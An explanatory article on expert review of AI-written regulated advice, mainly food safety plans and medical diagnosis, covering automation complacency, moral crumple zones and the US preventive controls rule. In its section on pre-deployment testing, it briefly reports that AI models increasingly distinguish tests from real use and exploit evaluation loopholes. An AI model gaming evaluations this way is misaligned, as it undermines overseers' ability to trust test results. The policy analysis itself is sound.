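# Expert Review of AI-Generated Regulated Advice and the Problem of Automation Complacency

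## What are expert review and automation complacency?

Expert review of AI-generated advice means having a qualified person check what an AI system has written before, or sometimes after, someone relies on it. It matters most for regulated advice, which is guidance where the law sets standards for its content or for who may give or approve it. Examples include food safety plans, medical treatment recommendations and legal filings. AI systems now draft all of these, and many regulators and professional bodies have responded by asking for a human expert to review the draft before anyone acts on it. A well-known threat to this review is automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine less than one should once it has seemed reliable for a while.

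### Regulated advice and who receives it

The law can regulate advice by specifying what correct advice contains. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a model Food Code for restaurants and shops, which states can adopt as binding law. In a fact sheet, the FDA (2024) gives two limits for cooling cooked food, from 135°F to 70°F (57°C to 21°C) within two hours, then to 41°F (5°C) or less within another four. *Cooling*, a sheet from Oregon's Foodborne Illness Prevention Program, lists these limits as a state rule, along with a requirement that mobile food units keep their cooling logs for 90 days. Advice that gives an Oregon caterer more time to cool food is wrong, whether it comes from a consultant or a chatbot.

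Law can also limit who gives the advice. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document on software that helps clinicians make decisions, defines a health care professional as someone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to administer health care. Some advice falls under both kinds of rule. A US food safety plan, for example, must cover certain hazards, and a person with the required training or experience must prepare it or oversee its preparation.

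Who can check an AI system's advice depends largely on who asked for it. A doctor who asks a software tool for a treatment recommendation can judge the answer, and doctors were responsible for such decisions long before these tools existed. Under US law, which builds on this, decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. One is that the software is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it.

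A soup manufacturer that asks an AI system for a food safety plan is in a weaker position, because it has a legal duty to make safe food but may employ nobody who can tell whether the plan is any good. Using AI doesn't reduce that duty. In the Institute of Food Technologists interview *Accountability Doesn't Change*, the food safety lawyer Bill Marler explains that US manufacturers are strictly liable for food that makes people ill. He has to prove that the product was defective and caused harm, regardless of whether the company was careful or used AI. A shop that resells a sealed can is liable only if it breached some duty, so how it used AI could matter. Marler expects AI to make food safer on the whole, but he sees "losing the human checkpoint" as the biggest risk.

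A member of the public who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together usually has no training to judge the answer and no expert at hand. Nobody reviews the answer unless the provider has arranged it. The FDA's criteria offer little help, because they cover only software for professionals. Decision support for patients can still count as a medical device, but the new guidance does not address consumer-facing tools, as the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

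### What expert review consists of

In expert review, a person qualified in the field checks an AI output and has the authority to change or reject it. In practice, the reviewer also needs access to the facts of the case and enough time.

Rules on human oversight of AI set similar standards, although many of them concern automated decisions about people and so offer a parallel rather than a direct precedent. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out what makes human involvement "meaningful" in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should have the training to understand the system's logic and limitations, consider the data behind the decision, and have the discretion and authority to change it. *Article 26* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires organisations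 that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither list includes time. The FDA comes closer, saying that software for time-critical decisions might not allow a professional to independently review the basis of a recommendation. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, explains in its summary that clinicians lack the time to do so. Covington notes that the FDA has not specified how urgent a decision must be to count as time-critical.

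An invented case shows how a signature can exist without any of the four. A company sells AI-written food safety procedures to caterers and advertises that a specialist signs every one. The specialist, Martin, came from the sales department and has never studied food microbiology. He sees the finished procedure but not the caterer's recipes or equipment, so he cannot know that this caterer chills its soup in 40-litre pots, which cool far too slowly to meet the times in the draft. His screen has an "approve" button and a comment box, but nobody reads the comments, and the procedure goes out at six o'clock whether or not he approves it. He signs all sixty procedures in a three-hour shift, which gives him three minutes for each.

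Replacing Martin with a food microbiologist would not help much. She would know that deep pots cool slowly, but not that this caterer uses them. Even if she guessed that they did, she could not block the document.

The comment box is what *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls a "pseudo-option", which only seems to let the person influence the outcome. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the regulator ICO, describes a real parallel in recruitment. In some hiring processes, a manager weighs up the successful candidate's responses and profile but rejects another candidate with a single click because of a low automated score. The ICO does not regard that click as meaningful involvement, even though a human made it.

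Sterz and colleagues give a more general account, in which the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this reliably only under four conditions. Causal power means that some available action would avert the harm. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the risk and about which action would avert it. Self-control means being able to choose that action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Fitting intentions means wanting to avert the harm.

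Of the four features, qualifications and access to the facts belong under epistemic access, authority belongs under causal power, and time helps with both knowledge and attention. None of them corresponds to intentions. A microbiologist with the recipes, the power to reject them and enough time may still mainly want to clear the queue. Sterz and colleagues argue that the three conditions other than good intentions are enough to make a person morally responsible for what happens, so a reviewer can be fully to blame for an error despite being no use in preventing it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses the same four conditions and suggests that motivating, satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. It concedes that interface designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly.

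### Before or after release, required or merely advised

Pre-release review is expert review that the reviewer must finish before the advice reaches the person who will act on it. Retrospective review is expert review of all or some outputs after their release. The ICO draws a similar line in ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). Human involvement happens while the organisation is making a decision. Human intervention happens afterwards, when the affected person asks someone to look again. (Retrospective review of advice need not wait for a complaint, so the match is loose.)

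A review the following week would come too late for the customers of the caterer with the deep pots, who would already have eaten the soup. It could still correct the procedure, warn other caterers who received the same mistake, and help the provider estimate how often its system is wrong. The ICO recommends analysing the results of human reviews for roughly this last reason, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. But it does not accept ad hoc spot checks as meaningful human involvement, because the decisions outside the sample are not checked.

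Structural requirements and disclaimers differ in what happens when nobody reviews the advice. A structural requirement, enforced by software or law, prevents the advice from being released or lawfully used until a reviewer has approved it. A disclaimer only tells users to consult an expert. Users already have the advice by the time they read the disclaimer, and the easiest thing to do is follow the advice immediately.

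Many oversight rules lie somewhere between the two, as the AI Act shows. It sets a structural requirement for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The article allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate. For high-risk systems in general, the article requires less. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system and to disregard, override or reverse its output, which makes a check possible but doesn't ensure that one happens. The FDA's criterion likewise depends on what the software enables a doctor to review, not on whether a doctor reviews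 it.

### Complacency, bias and overreliance

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually because it has seemed reliable. A glance is probably enough for a spellchecker's corrections but probably not for a cooling procedure. Marler guesses that AI will eventually give better answers than people maybe 95% of the time, and worries about the remaining 5%. If one procedure in twenty were wrong, a reviewer who approved everything unread would still be right nineteen times out of twenty and would see little sign of a problem in an ordinary week.

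Automation bias means giving an automated recommendation more weight than it deserves against other evidence. It differs from complacency, which is a failure to check, because a reviewer can check the evidence and still be biased. Suppose an AI system reports that a kitchen cooled a batch of rice in time. A complacent reviewer never opens the temperature log, while a biased one opens it, finds a reading that is far too high, and decides that the thermometer must have been faulty.

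Overreliance is accepting AI output that one should have rejected or corrected, whatever the cause. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is a feeling. Their definition also covers handing a task to an AI system when one should not have. They list complacency and automation bias among the explanations researchers have given, but people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Martin overrelies each time he signs a faulty procedure, but with three minutes and no recipes he could hardly have done otherwise, so warning him about complacency would not help. Qualified people overrely too, as did the lawyers cited by Ibrahim and colleagues who filed a court brief with six AI-generated citations to cases that did not exist.

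Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, is the usual reference for how complacency and bias relate. Researchers had typically treated the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed with the automated one for a person's attention. Both problems affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

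The studies in that review predate today's language models, so the effects may not be the same size with these systems. They still give reason to doubt the approach in Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of a tendency to over-rely on output. The article's term for this tendency is automation bias, which blurs the difference between a cause and its result. Parasuraman and Manzey's evidence suggests that telling reviewers about the problem does little to prevent it.

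### Errors of commission and omission

An error of commission is following the system's wrong advice. Suppose an AI-written procedure tells a kitchen to cool soup from 135°F to 70°F within four hours and then to 41°F within another two. The numbers look familiar because the Food Code also allows six hours in total. But the draft has swapped the two time limits, so the soup can spend four hours in the warmer range, which the code limits to two because bacteria can grow there. A reviewer who signs the procedure and a cook who follows it both commit the error. The mistake is at least visible on the page, and anyone who compares the procedure with the code will find it.

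A reviewer makes an error of omission when they miss something because the system did not mention it. Suppose the AI system drafts an allergen statement for a sauce. The draft correctly lists milk and wheat but leaves out the sesame in the sauce's tahini. A reviewer can verify every word of that statement and still approve a dangerous label. To find the gap, the reviewer has to work out the allergens from the recipe, which takes longer than reading the statement and is impossible for someone who, like Martin, never sees the recipe.

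Researchers do not entirely agree on what causes these errors. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both to automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, attribute errors that follow incorrect advice to automation bias and errors that follow missing advice to complacency. But incorrect advice can also get through because of complacency in the ordinary sense, as when a reviewer approves the swapped cooling times without reading them. It is safer to record which error occurred and treat its cause as a separate question.

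Neither error shows in the paperwork, because a signed plan looks the same whether the reviewer compared it with the recipe and the rule or scrolled to the end and clicked. An inspector can confirm that a reviewer has the right certificate, the files, the power to reject and a reasonable workload, but cannot tell from these whether the reviewer checked the plan. Sterz and colleagues report that research on human oversight up to 2024 gave mixed results, with operators catching the system's errors in some studies and letting them through in others. The question for any rule of this kind is therefore whether the required reviewers actually check. The most direct measure is the detection rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer notices and adequately corrects.

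## Why require expert review, and what are the objections?

A structural requirement for expert review needs a stronger justification than a disclaimer because it keeps advice from users until a reviewer has approved it. The four arguments for it are that users cannot recognise a wrong answer, the AI system lacks facts about the case, someone has to answer for harm, and firms check too little unless they are made to. Most of these premises are empirical, so they can hold for one kind of advice and fail for another.

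### Users cannot recognise a wrong answer

The simplest argument for expert review has two empirical premises: the user cannot tell when the advice is wrong, and an expert can. If both are true, an expert should check the advice before the user acts on it.

The evidence for the first premise is fairly good. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of voice design in AI self-diagnosis tools, points out that patients have no training to interpret symptoms, weigh competing diagnoses or judge how reliable an output is in their own case. They therefore have few independent ways to check the output. Yet in the survey behind *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted large language models at least somewhat on topics that included health and legal matters, and regular users trusted them more.

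Trusting AI advice would do little harm if people could spot its errors. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how Reddit users check legal advice from AI. A minority compared the answers of several models, and some posted the advice for other users to judge before acting on it. Others acted on advice because it read like a lawyer's and reassured them. Even comparing models is a weak check, since two models can make the same mistake.

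AI advice can also be good overall but dangerous in places. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025) describes a study in which clinicians rated AI answers as high quality overall, although some gave the wrong emergency helpline or endorsed detoxing at home. A patient who doesn't know that withdrawal can be dangerous has no reason to question the advice to detox at home.

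The premise about experts is harder to defend, because AI systems now outperform doctors at some of the work doctors would review. The best-known example is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which Microsoft's researchers tested in an October 2026 study in *Science*.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the design in an earlier version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. Once the doctor or system commits to a diagnosis, another model compares it with the published one and marks it correct if treatment would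 stay largely the same. In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. For example, one keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, while another looks for evidence against the leading candidate.

In the *Science* study, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% of these cases correctly and generalist physicians 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. The physicians could consult reference materials, whereas in the earlier version they could not and scored 20%. On 325 more ordinary cases from emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. Most of the advantage came from the underlying language model. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with only a short prompt. In another study, covered by Semafor's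 *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

The doctors' score of 36%, against the system's 83%, is a weaker objection to having doctors check the system than it seems, because the comparison was hard on them. They were generalists working alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle such cases, as UA.News points out. Every patient in the journal's cases was ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find disease in a healthy person. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency records corrected the answer key's diagnosis in 13. Diagnosis is also only part of medicine. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount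 Sinai Health System, said of another diagnostic study that reaching a tricky final diagnosis doesn't necessarily reflect real clinical medicine, where outcomes are subtler.

A more basic reply is that the doctors in Microsoft's study were diagnosing from scratch, while a reviewer checks an existing answer. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may still notice that the proposed drug is unsafe for a patient with failing kidneys.

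Such a reviewer helps overall only if they correct more answers than they spoil. Suppose the system is right in a share *p* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *d* of its wrong answers (the detection rate) and spoils a share *s* of its right ones. Review raises accuracy only if (1 − *p*) × *d* is greater than *p* × *s*. For a system that is right 83.2% of the time, *d* must be more than about five times *s*. A reviewer who corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones raises accuracy slightly, to 84.1%. One who corrects the same share but spoils 10% lowers it to 79.9%. For a system that is right 95% of the time, *d* must be more than nineteen times *s*.

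Experts do sometimes resist good answers. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites a randomised study in which ChatGPT alone reasoned better about complex cases than doctors using it. However, the formula treats all errors as equal, and a reviewer who catches only the few fatal ones may be worth having even if average accuracy falls. The argument therefore survives in a narrower form. An expert need not know more than the AI system, but has to catch enough of its serious errors to outweigh the right answers they wrongly change, which becomes harder as the system improves.

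### Correct advice depends on local facts

The second argument for review is that the right advice depends on local facts that the reviewer has and the AI system lacks. A system with perfect knowledge of food microbiology can still give a caterer bad advice if nobody has told it that the caterer uses deep soup pots. Nobody seriously disputes that advice depends on local facts, but whether the system lacks them and whether the reviewer has them are empirical questions, and the answers vary between services.

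The obvious objection is that the system can ask for missing details. Nori and colleagues describe a patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, who had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests costing $3,431 in total, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO, running on the same model, considered what toxins a patient might find in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser. The answer was yes, a blood test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795. A food safety service could likewise ask how deep a caterer's pots are.

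However, the gatekeeper is a much better source of information than most caterers. It answered from files that clinicians had compiled, so its answers did not suffer from faulty memory. When a file contained no answer, it generated a plausible one consistent with the rest of the case, so that missing information would not be a hint. Real patients hesitate and leave things out, as IBTimes UK notes. A caterer may guess, or describe how the kitchen is supposed to run. Someone in the kitchen can see the pots, as well as problems that no questionnaire covered, such as an overloaded fridge.

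This reply supports review by a person who knows the site or has its records, but not by a remote reviewer who reads the same form that the AI system received. Even the case for a local reviewer may weaken as companies connect AI to their sensors and records. In IFT's *When AI Signals Risk*, the food industry lawyer Shawn Stevens predicts wider use of AI to monitor records and detect equipment problems. He expects more difficulty in areas such as environmental control, where experience and instinct matter.

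### Someone identifiable must answer for harm

The third argument rests on the moral premise that when advice injures someone, an identifiable person or organisation should answer for it. An AI system can't pay damages or lose a professional licence, but a named reviewer can do both, so the law should require one.

American food manufacturers would be legally accountable even without a reviewer, contrary to this argument's assumption that nobody would be. They are strictly liable for food that makes people ill, as Marler explained, and Stevens says that this includes a company whose AI-written food safety program turns out to be wrong. Under the Park Doctrine, prosecutors can also convict executives of a misdemeanour without proving that they knew of the violation or took part in it. Stevens says that in practice the questions are whether an executive was aware of a circumstance that could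 lead to contamination, could have eliminated it, and failed to. He thinks a warning from an AI system might count as awareness.

Naming a reviewer adds a person responsible for stopping a particular document if it is faulty. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, shows how that role can become unfair. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

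One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Yet managers had ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters, and designers had given the operators no direct way to check the water level.

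A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to recognise her as a person. The car was a Volvo whose own automatic braking did not work while Uber's software was in control. The local police chief still suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

Elish also gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The blame went to the manufacturer. Investigators had spent months on the cause by the time the story became public. The technicians also could not have known that anything had gone wrong, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose.

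The contrast matters for expert review because a signature suggests that the signer could have known. Martin never sees a recipe, so he has little more chance of catching a mistake than a Therac technician had. But his name is on the document, so after an outbreak he would look like one of the Three Mile Island operators.

Certification rules can create the same unfairness. Under the US standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can count as having failed. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) adds that US aviation rules hold pilots legally responsible even while software is flying the plane.

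Elish studied how the press and public assign blame, not how courts assign liability. She chose cases that illustrate her idea, so they show that moral crumple zones occur but not how often. The cases also suggest a remedy, because the unfairness lies in the gap between responsibility and control. A rule narrows that gap if it gives reviewers the recipes, enough time and the power to reject a draft, but widens it if it requires only a signature.

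In food, the company using an AI-written plan may take the blame for the system's errors, rather than the reviewer. If a small soup company relies on a faulty plan, the company is strictly liable, although the developer had far more control over what the system produced.

### Firms and users check too little

An expert check costs money today, while the harm from a wrong answer is rare, comes later and often falls on someone else. If these empirical claims are right, a company that considers only its own costs will check less than it should, and a legal requirement can make up the difference.

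Expert review can save more money than it costs overall and still lose money for the business that pays for it. As an invented example, suppose that an expert check of a caterer's cooling procedure costs $20, that one procedure in 20 is wrong, and that one wrong procedure in 500 causes an outbreak. One unchecked procedure in 10,000 then causes an outbreak. If an outbreak costs $1 million in all, the expected harm is $100 per procedure. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong procedures prevents $50 of that harm, so the $20 is well spent. But most victims may never trace their illness to the caterer. If the caterer pays for only a tenth of the harm, the check saves it only $5, and a caterer trying to keep its own costs down will skip the check.

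With the same figures, however, a check with a detection rate below 20% prevents less than $20 of harm, so requiring it wastes money even when everyone's losses are counted.

In food, the support for these premises comes mostly from people's experience. Stevens's main concern about AI is that companies will adopt it to cut their quality assurance staff. Marler, speaking to IFT, worries that people stop questioning a system that appears to work. Neither lawyer offers measurements. Strict liability also counts against the premises, because a manufacturer that expects its victims to sue already has a reason to check. The argument is therefore weaker where illness is easier to trace. It also needs adjusting for members of the public, who bear much of the harm themselves when they follow bad advice. If they check too little, it is more likely because they underestimate how often the answers are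 wrong.

The main objection is that review can cost more than the advice is worth to the person who needs it, who may then get no advice. Nori and colleagues put the cost of running the language model at about 15 cents a case. The physicians in their experiment spent nearly 12 minutes on each case. If review took that long, the reviewer's time would make up almost the whole price of the advice.

Many people already go without professional help. Owens and colleagues discuss the use of AI for legal problems in the context of persistent gaps in access to justice. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists provider shortages and cost among the problems behind the state's trial of AI prescription renewals. A tenant who has an eviction notice and cannot afford a lawyer gains nothing from a rule that allows him only lawyer-approved AI advice. A burdensome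 rule could also make food less safe if it discouraged companies from using helpful AI. Marler expects that retailers that do not use such tools will eventually fall below the standard of care.

The strength of this objection depends on what people do when they can't get the advice. A caterer waiting for an AI-written cooling procedure can read the FDA's fact sheet, which is free and safer than a procedure with the two time limits swapped. The tenant may have no such fallback, and waiting won't extend his deadline. A regulator could reasonably require pre-release review for the caterer's procedure, where a good fallback exists and the harm is hard to undo, and accept retrospective review of basic information for tenants.

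Dropping the expert review requirement shifts the work of checking to the people least equipped to do it, as Owens and colleagues observe.

### Review as false reassurance

All of these arguments except the one about accountability depend directly on reviewers catching errors, and even that one is hard to defend if they can't. Ben Green (2021), a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, challenges this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight the policies require. Second, as a result, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without addressing what is wrong with them. Agencies adopt the algorithms with a false sense of security, and both they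 and their vendors can avoid accountability for the harm.

On this view, useless review is worse than none. A caterer given food safety procedures straight from a chatbot might wonder how anyone knows they are safe. The label "Approved by a specialist" stops the caterer wondering, even if the specialist's review was useless. The law can create a similar problem. The US exemption for clinical decision support software depends partly on a doctor's ability to review a recommendation. If doctors seldom do so, the exemption has replaced a check on the software with one that rarely takes place.

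Green has continued to stress the practical obstacles. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he says the people who oversee Google's automated decisions on Gmail accounts have many cases to review and a tight schedule.

His first claim is empirical and may be truer of some tasks than others. A microbiologist checking a cooling procedure can compare it with the Food Code, but a caseworker overseeing a prediction about whether someone will commit a crime has no answer to compare it with, because the event hasn't happened yet. Sterz and colleagues found mixed results in the wider research, so we can't assume that review works or conclude that it never does. The claim about legitimacy requires evidence that agencies or customers would have rejected the flawed system, or insisted on a better one, if no human had been overseeing it. That seems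 likely in some cases, but it would be hard to prove.

Green proposes a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight, rather than removing the humans. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show that empirical evidence supports its planned human oversight. The public must then have a chance to review this justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Applied to food safety procedures, the first stage would require Martin's employer to measure his detection rate before relying on his signature.

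### What critics would require instead or as well

Green's proposal and several other alternatives change who has to prove what. They shift effort from individual outputs towards the system, its content or its developer.

Regulators could require proof of performance before deployment. The developer would test the system on a representative set of questions with known answers, and regulators would set a maximum error rate, with stricter limits for dangerous errors. Testing costs the same however many people later use the system, which makes it attractive where review is slow. But showing that serious errors are rare takes many test cases. A system that makes no serious errors in 300 cases may still make one in every hundred answers. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 representative cases without a serious error.

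The test cases also have to resemble real use. Microsoft's test included no healthy people, so its figures don't show how well the system would handle a healthy person who asks a chatbot about a headache. Microsoft plans further testing with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal treatment and researchers will compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions.

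Testing also has a problem specific to AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that reliable testing before deployment has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. It also describes current abilities as "jagged", meaning that a system can do well on hard tasks and fail at easier ones. A good average score is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. Expert review examines the actual answer, so it does not depend on the test having been realistic.

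With *approved content*, experts write or approve a library of answers in advance, and the AI system may only select from it. The FDA's cooling limits would appear in the approved wording every time, so the system could not swap the two time limits. One review could serve thousands of users, so experts could spend more time on it than they could on each individual answer. The system could still choose the wrong entry. For example, a correct passage about cooling soup in shallow pans is bad advice for a kitchen that uses deep pots. If the library has no entry on an unusual product, the system must either refuse to answer or send the user to an expert. This method suits advice that many people need in the same form, but food safety plans often have to differ because they depend on particular recipes and equipment.

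*Licensing.* An authority could license an AI system for defined tasks, as it licenses a doctor or approves a device, and could withdraw the licence if the system did badly. Someone would then have continuing responsibility for monitoring the results. Deciding what to license is hard. Elish criticises regulators for certifying an autopilot as software when software, hardware and crew together fly the plane. A licence for an AI system that drafts food safety plans would have the same weakness if it ignored the people who supply the facts and check the drafts. A system that can produce an answer to almost any question is also much harder to certify than one with a fixed set of functions, a problem Elish leaves open. Developers also replace their models often, so a licence would have to specify when a new model needs new tests. For example, Microsoft's earlier results used o3, while its best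 results in the *Science* study came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*Developer liability.* Making developers pay for harm puts the cost on the party with the most control over the system, and it most directly addresses the worry that firms check too little. Strict liability for food manufacturers is a possible model. However, the company behind the Utah trial disclaims liability in its terms of service. Even without such terms, liability works only if victims can trace their illness to the advice and the developer has enough money to pay them. Compensation also comes after the harm, too late for anyone the advice has killed.

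Liability is attractive because regulators would not have to decide how much expert review is enough. A developer that had to pay for every outbreak could hire a microbiologist, build a library of approved answers or improve its model, and it would keep the microbiologist only if she caught enough errors to justify her salary.

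## How does expert review work in food safety?

Many US food manufacturers must by law involve an expert in writing their food safety plans, whether or not they use AI. This requirement, which predates today's chatbots, makes a particular person responsible for the plan. However, it leaves out some businesses and documents and does not specify how closely the expert must check a draft.

### HACCP and the food safety plan

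Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) is the standard method of finding food hazards and controlling them at set steps of production. It has seven principles, which a company making chilled chicken soup might apply like this:

1. Analyse the hazards. Some bacteria form spores that survive cooking and can grow if the soup then cools slowly.
2. Find the critical control points, the steps where control is essential to prevent a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For this soup, cooling is one.
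3. Set critical limits, such as the longest time the soup may take to reach fridge temperature.
4. Monitor the limits by logging the temperature of each batch.
5. Decide in advance what to do when something goes wrong, such as discarding a batch that cooled too slowly and repairing the chiller.
6. Verify that the system works, for instance by checking that the thermometers are accurate.
7. Keep records of all this.

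A HACCP plan depends on prerequisite programmes, such as cleaning, pest control and staff hygiene, which keep the whole plant fit for making food. In its HACCP programme for dairies, the FDA requires plants to write down their prerequisite programmes before they implement a HACCP plan.

*Current Good Manufacturing Practice, Hazard Analysis, and Risk-Based Preventive Controls*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, 2015), is the main US rule for food factories and builds on HACCP. Companies must control hazards at any critical control points they have and use other controls where needed, such as those for allergens, sanitation and suppliers. The written food safety plan must contain the hazard analysis, the controls, and the procedures for monitoring, corrective action, verification and recalls.

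### The preventive controls qualified individual

Under section 117.126 of the rule, one or more preventive controls qualified individuals (PCQIs) must prepare the food safety plan or oversee its preparation. Section 117.180 lists their other tasks. A PCQI must carry out or oversee:

- validation of the controls, which means obtaining and evaluating scientific evidence that they will control the hazards
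- review of the plant's records, normally within seven working days for monitoring and corrective actions
- reanalysis of the whole plan at least every three years, and of all or part of it sooner if, for example, a change in the plant could create a new hazard
- written justifications for extending certain deadlines or for deciding that a control needs no validation.

The record review happens after the fact, while validation normally happens before the company puts the plan into use. But the PCQI may take up to 90 days from the start of production, or longer with a written justification, if needed to show that the controls work as designed.

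People can qualify as preventive controls qualified individuals (PCQIs) by completing training at least equivalent to a curriculum that the FDA recognises, or by gaining the same knowledge on the job. They don't need a certificate. In its *Frequently Asked Questions on FSMA* (the Food Safety Modernization Act), the FDA explains that it generally assesses the plan, not the individual's documented qualifications. If the plan has deficiencies, the PCQI may need more training, whatever their records show.

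Even if a signed food safety plan is sound, that does not show that anyone checked it. An inspector may not see a faulty plan until long after the company began using it.

A PCQI need not work for the company and can serve several sites, according to Penn State Extension's *What is a Preventive Controls Qualified Individual?*. The PCQI provisions don't require a plant visit, but the hazard analysis must consider the design and condition of the facility and its equipment. In answer to a company that makes an identical product at three sites, the FDA emphasises that the underlying law is directed at each facility. A consultant who reviews plans remotely can therefore be legally qualified but lack the facts needed to make a plan right for a particular plant.

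eCFR's *Additional requirements applying to the food safety plan* requires the owner, operator or agent in charge to sign and date the plan when it is first complete and whenever it changes. The signer does not have to be the preventive controls qualified individual (PCQI).

Some businesses don't need a PCQI. According to NC State Extension's *Preventive Controls Rules FAQs* (2017), the rule generally applies to facilities that must register with the FDA. Restaurants and shops are exempt, according to the lawyers Minsk, Dona and colleagues (2025), and caterers generally count as restaurants. The caterer with the deep soup pots would therefore have to meet the state's cooling rules but would not need a PCQI.

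Very small manufacturers, with average annual sales below $1 million adjusted for inflation, can also avoid the requirement by attesting to the FDA either that they have identified their hazards and are controlling them, or that they comply with state or local food safety law. Someone starting a small sauce company could base the first kind of attestation on a chatbot's hazard analysis that no expert has seen.

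### When a chatbot drafts the plan

Companies are already using AI for this work, although nobody knows how many. *Insights on Artificial Intelligence Use in Food Safety* (Ferguson, 2026) reports a survey of 141 people, most of them in food safety or quality jobs. Only 41% said that their organisation used AI in food safety or manufacturing, but several who answered "no" then described using it themselves. Most of the tools were general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Copilot, which people used to draft HACCP plans and other documents. One respondent used AI like a member of the HACCP team and said it was "the only member". Another said that some companies let AI do hazard analysis when their staff did not understand the subject or the reasons for the controls.

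A survey of this size can't show how common such cases are. Its main finding about benefits was that AI saved time, with many respondents reporting that it had at least halved the time some tasks took. Ferguson found little hard data connecting AI with safer food. (He also used AI to draft the article, in under an hour over a hotel breakfast, and says that he always has to verify what the tool produces.)

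In a factory covered by the US rule, a company may use a chatbot to write the entire food safety plan, but a preventive controls qualified individual (PCQI) must oversee its preparation. The rule requires a PCQI to be a person with the necessary education, training or experience, so AI cannot lawfully fill the role. The rule therefore needs no amendment to require a responsible expert when AI writes the plan.

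The rule is much less clear about what overseeing involves. Its long list of definitions does not include "oversee". Suppose a chatbot drafts the chilled soup plan. One PCQI compares the draft with the recipe, watches a batch go through the chiller and looks for hazards the draft omits. Another reads the draft once and finds it sensible. Both could say they oversaw its preparation. The FDA could object to the second PCQI's work if the plan proved deficient, but the rule specifies no minimum check.

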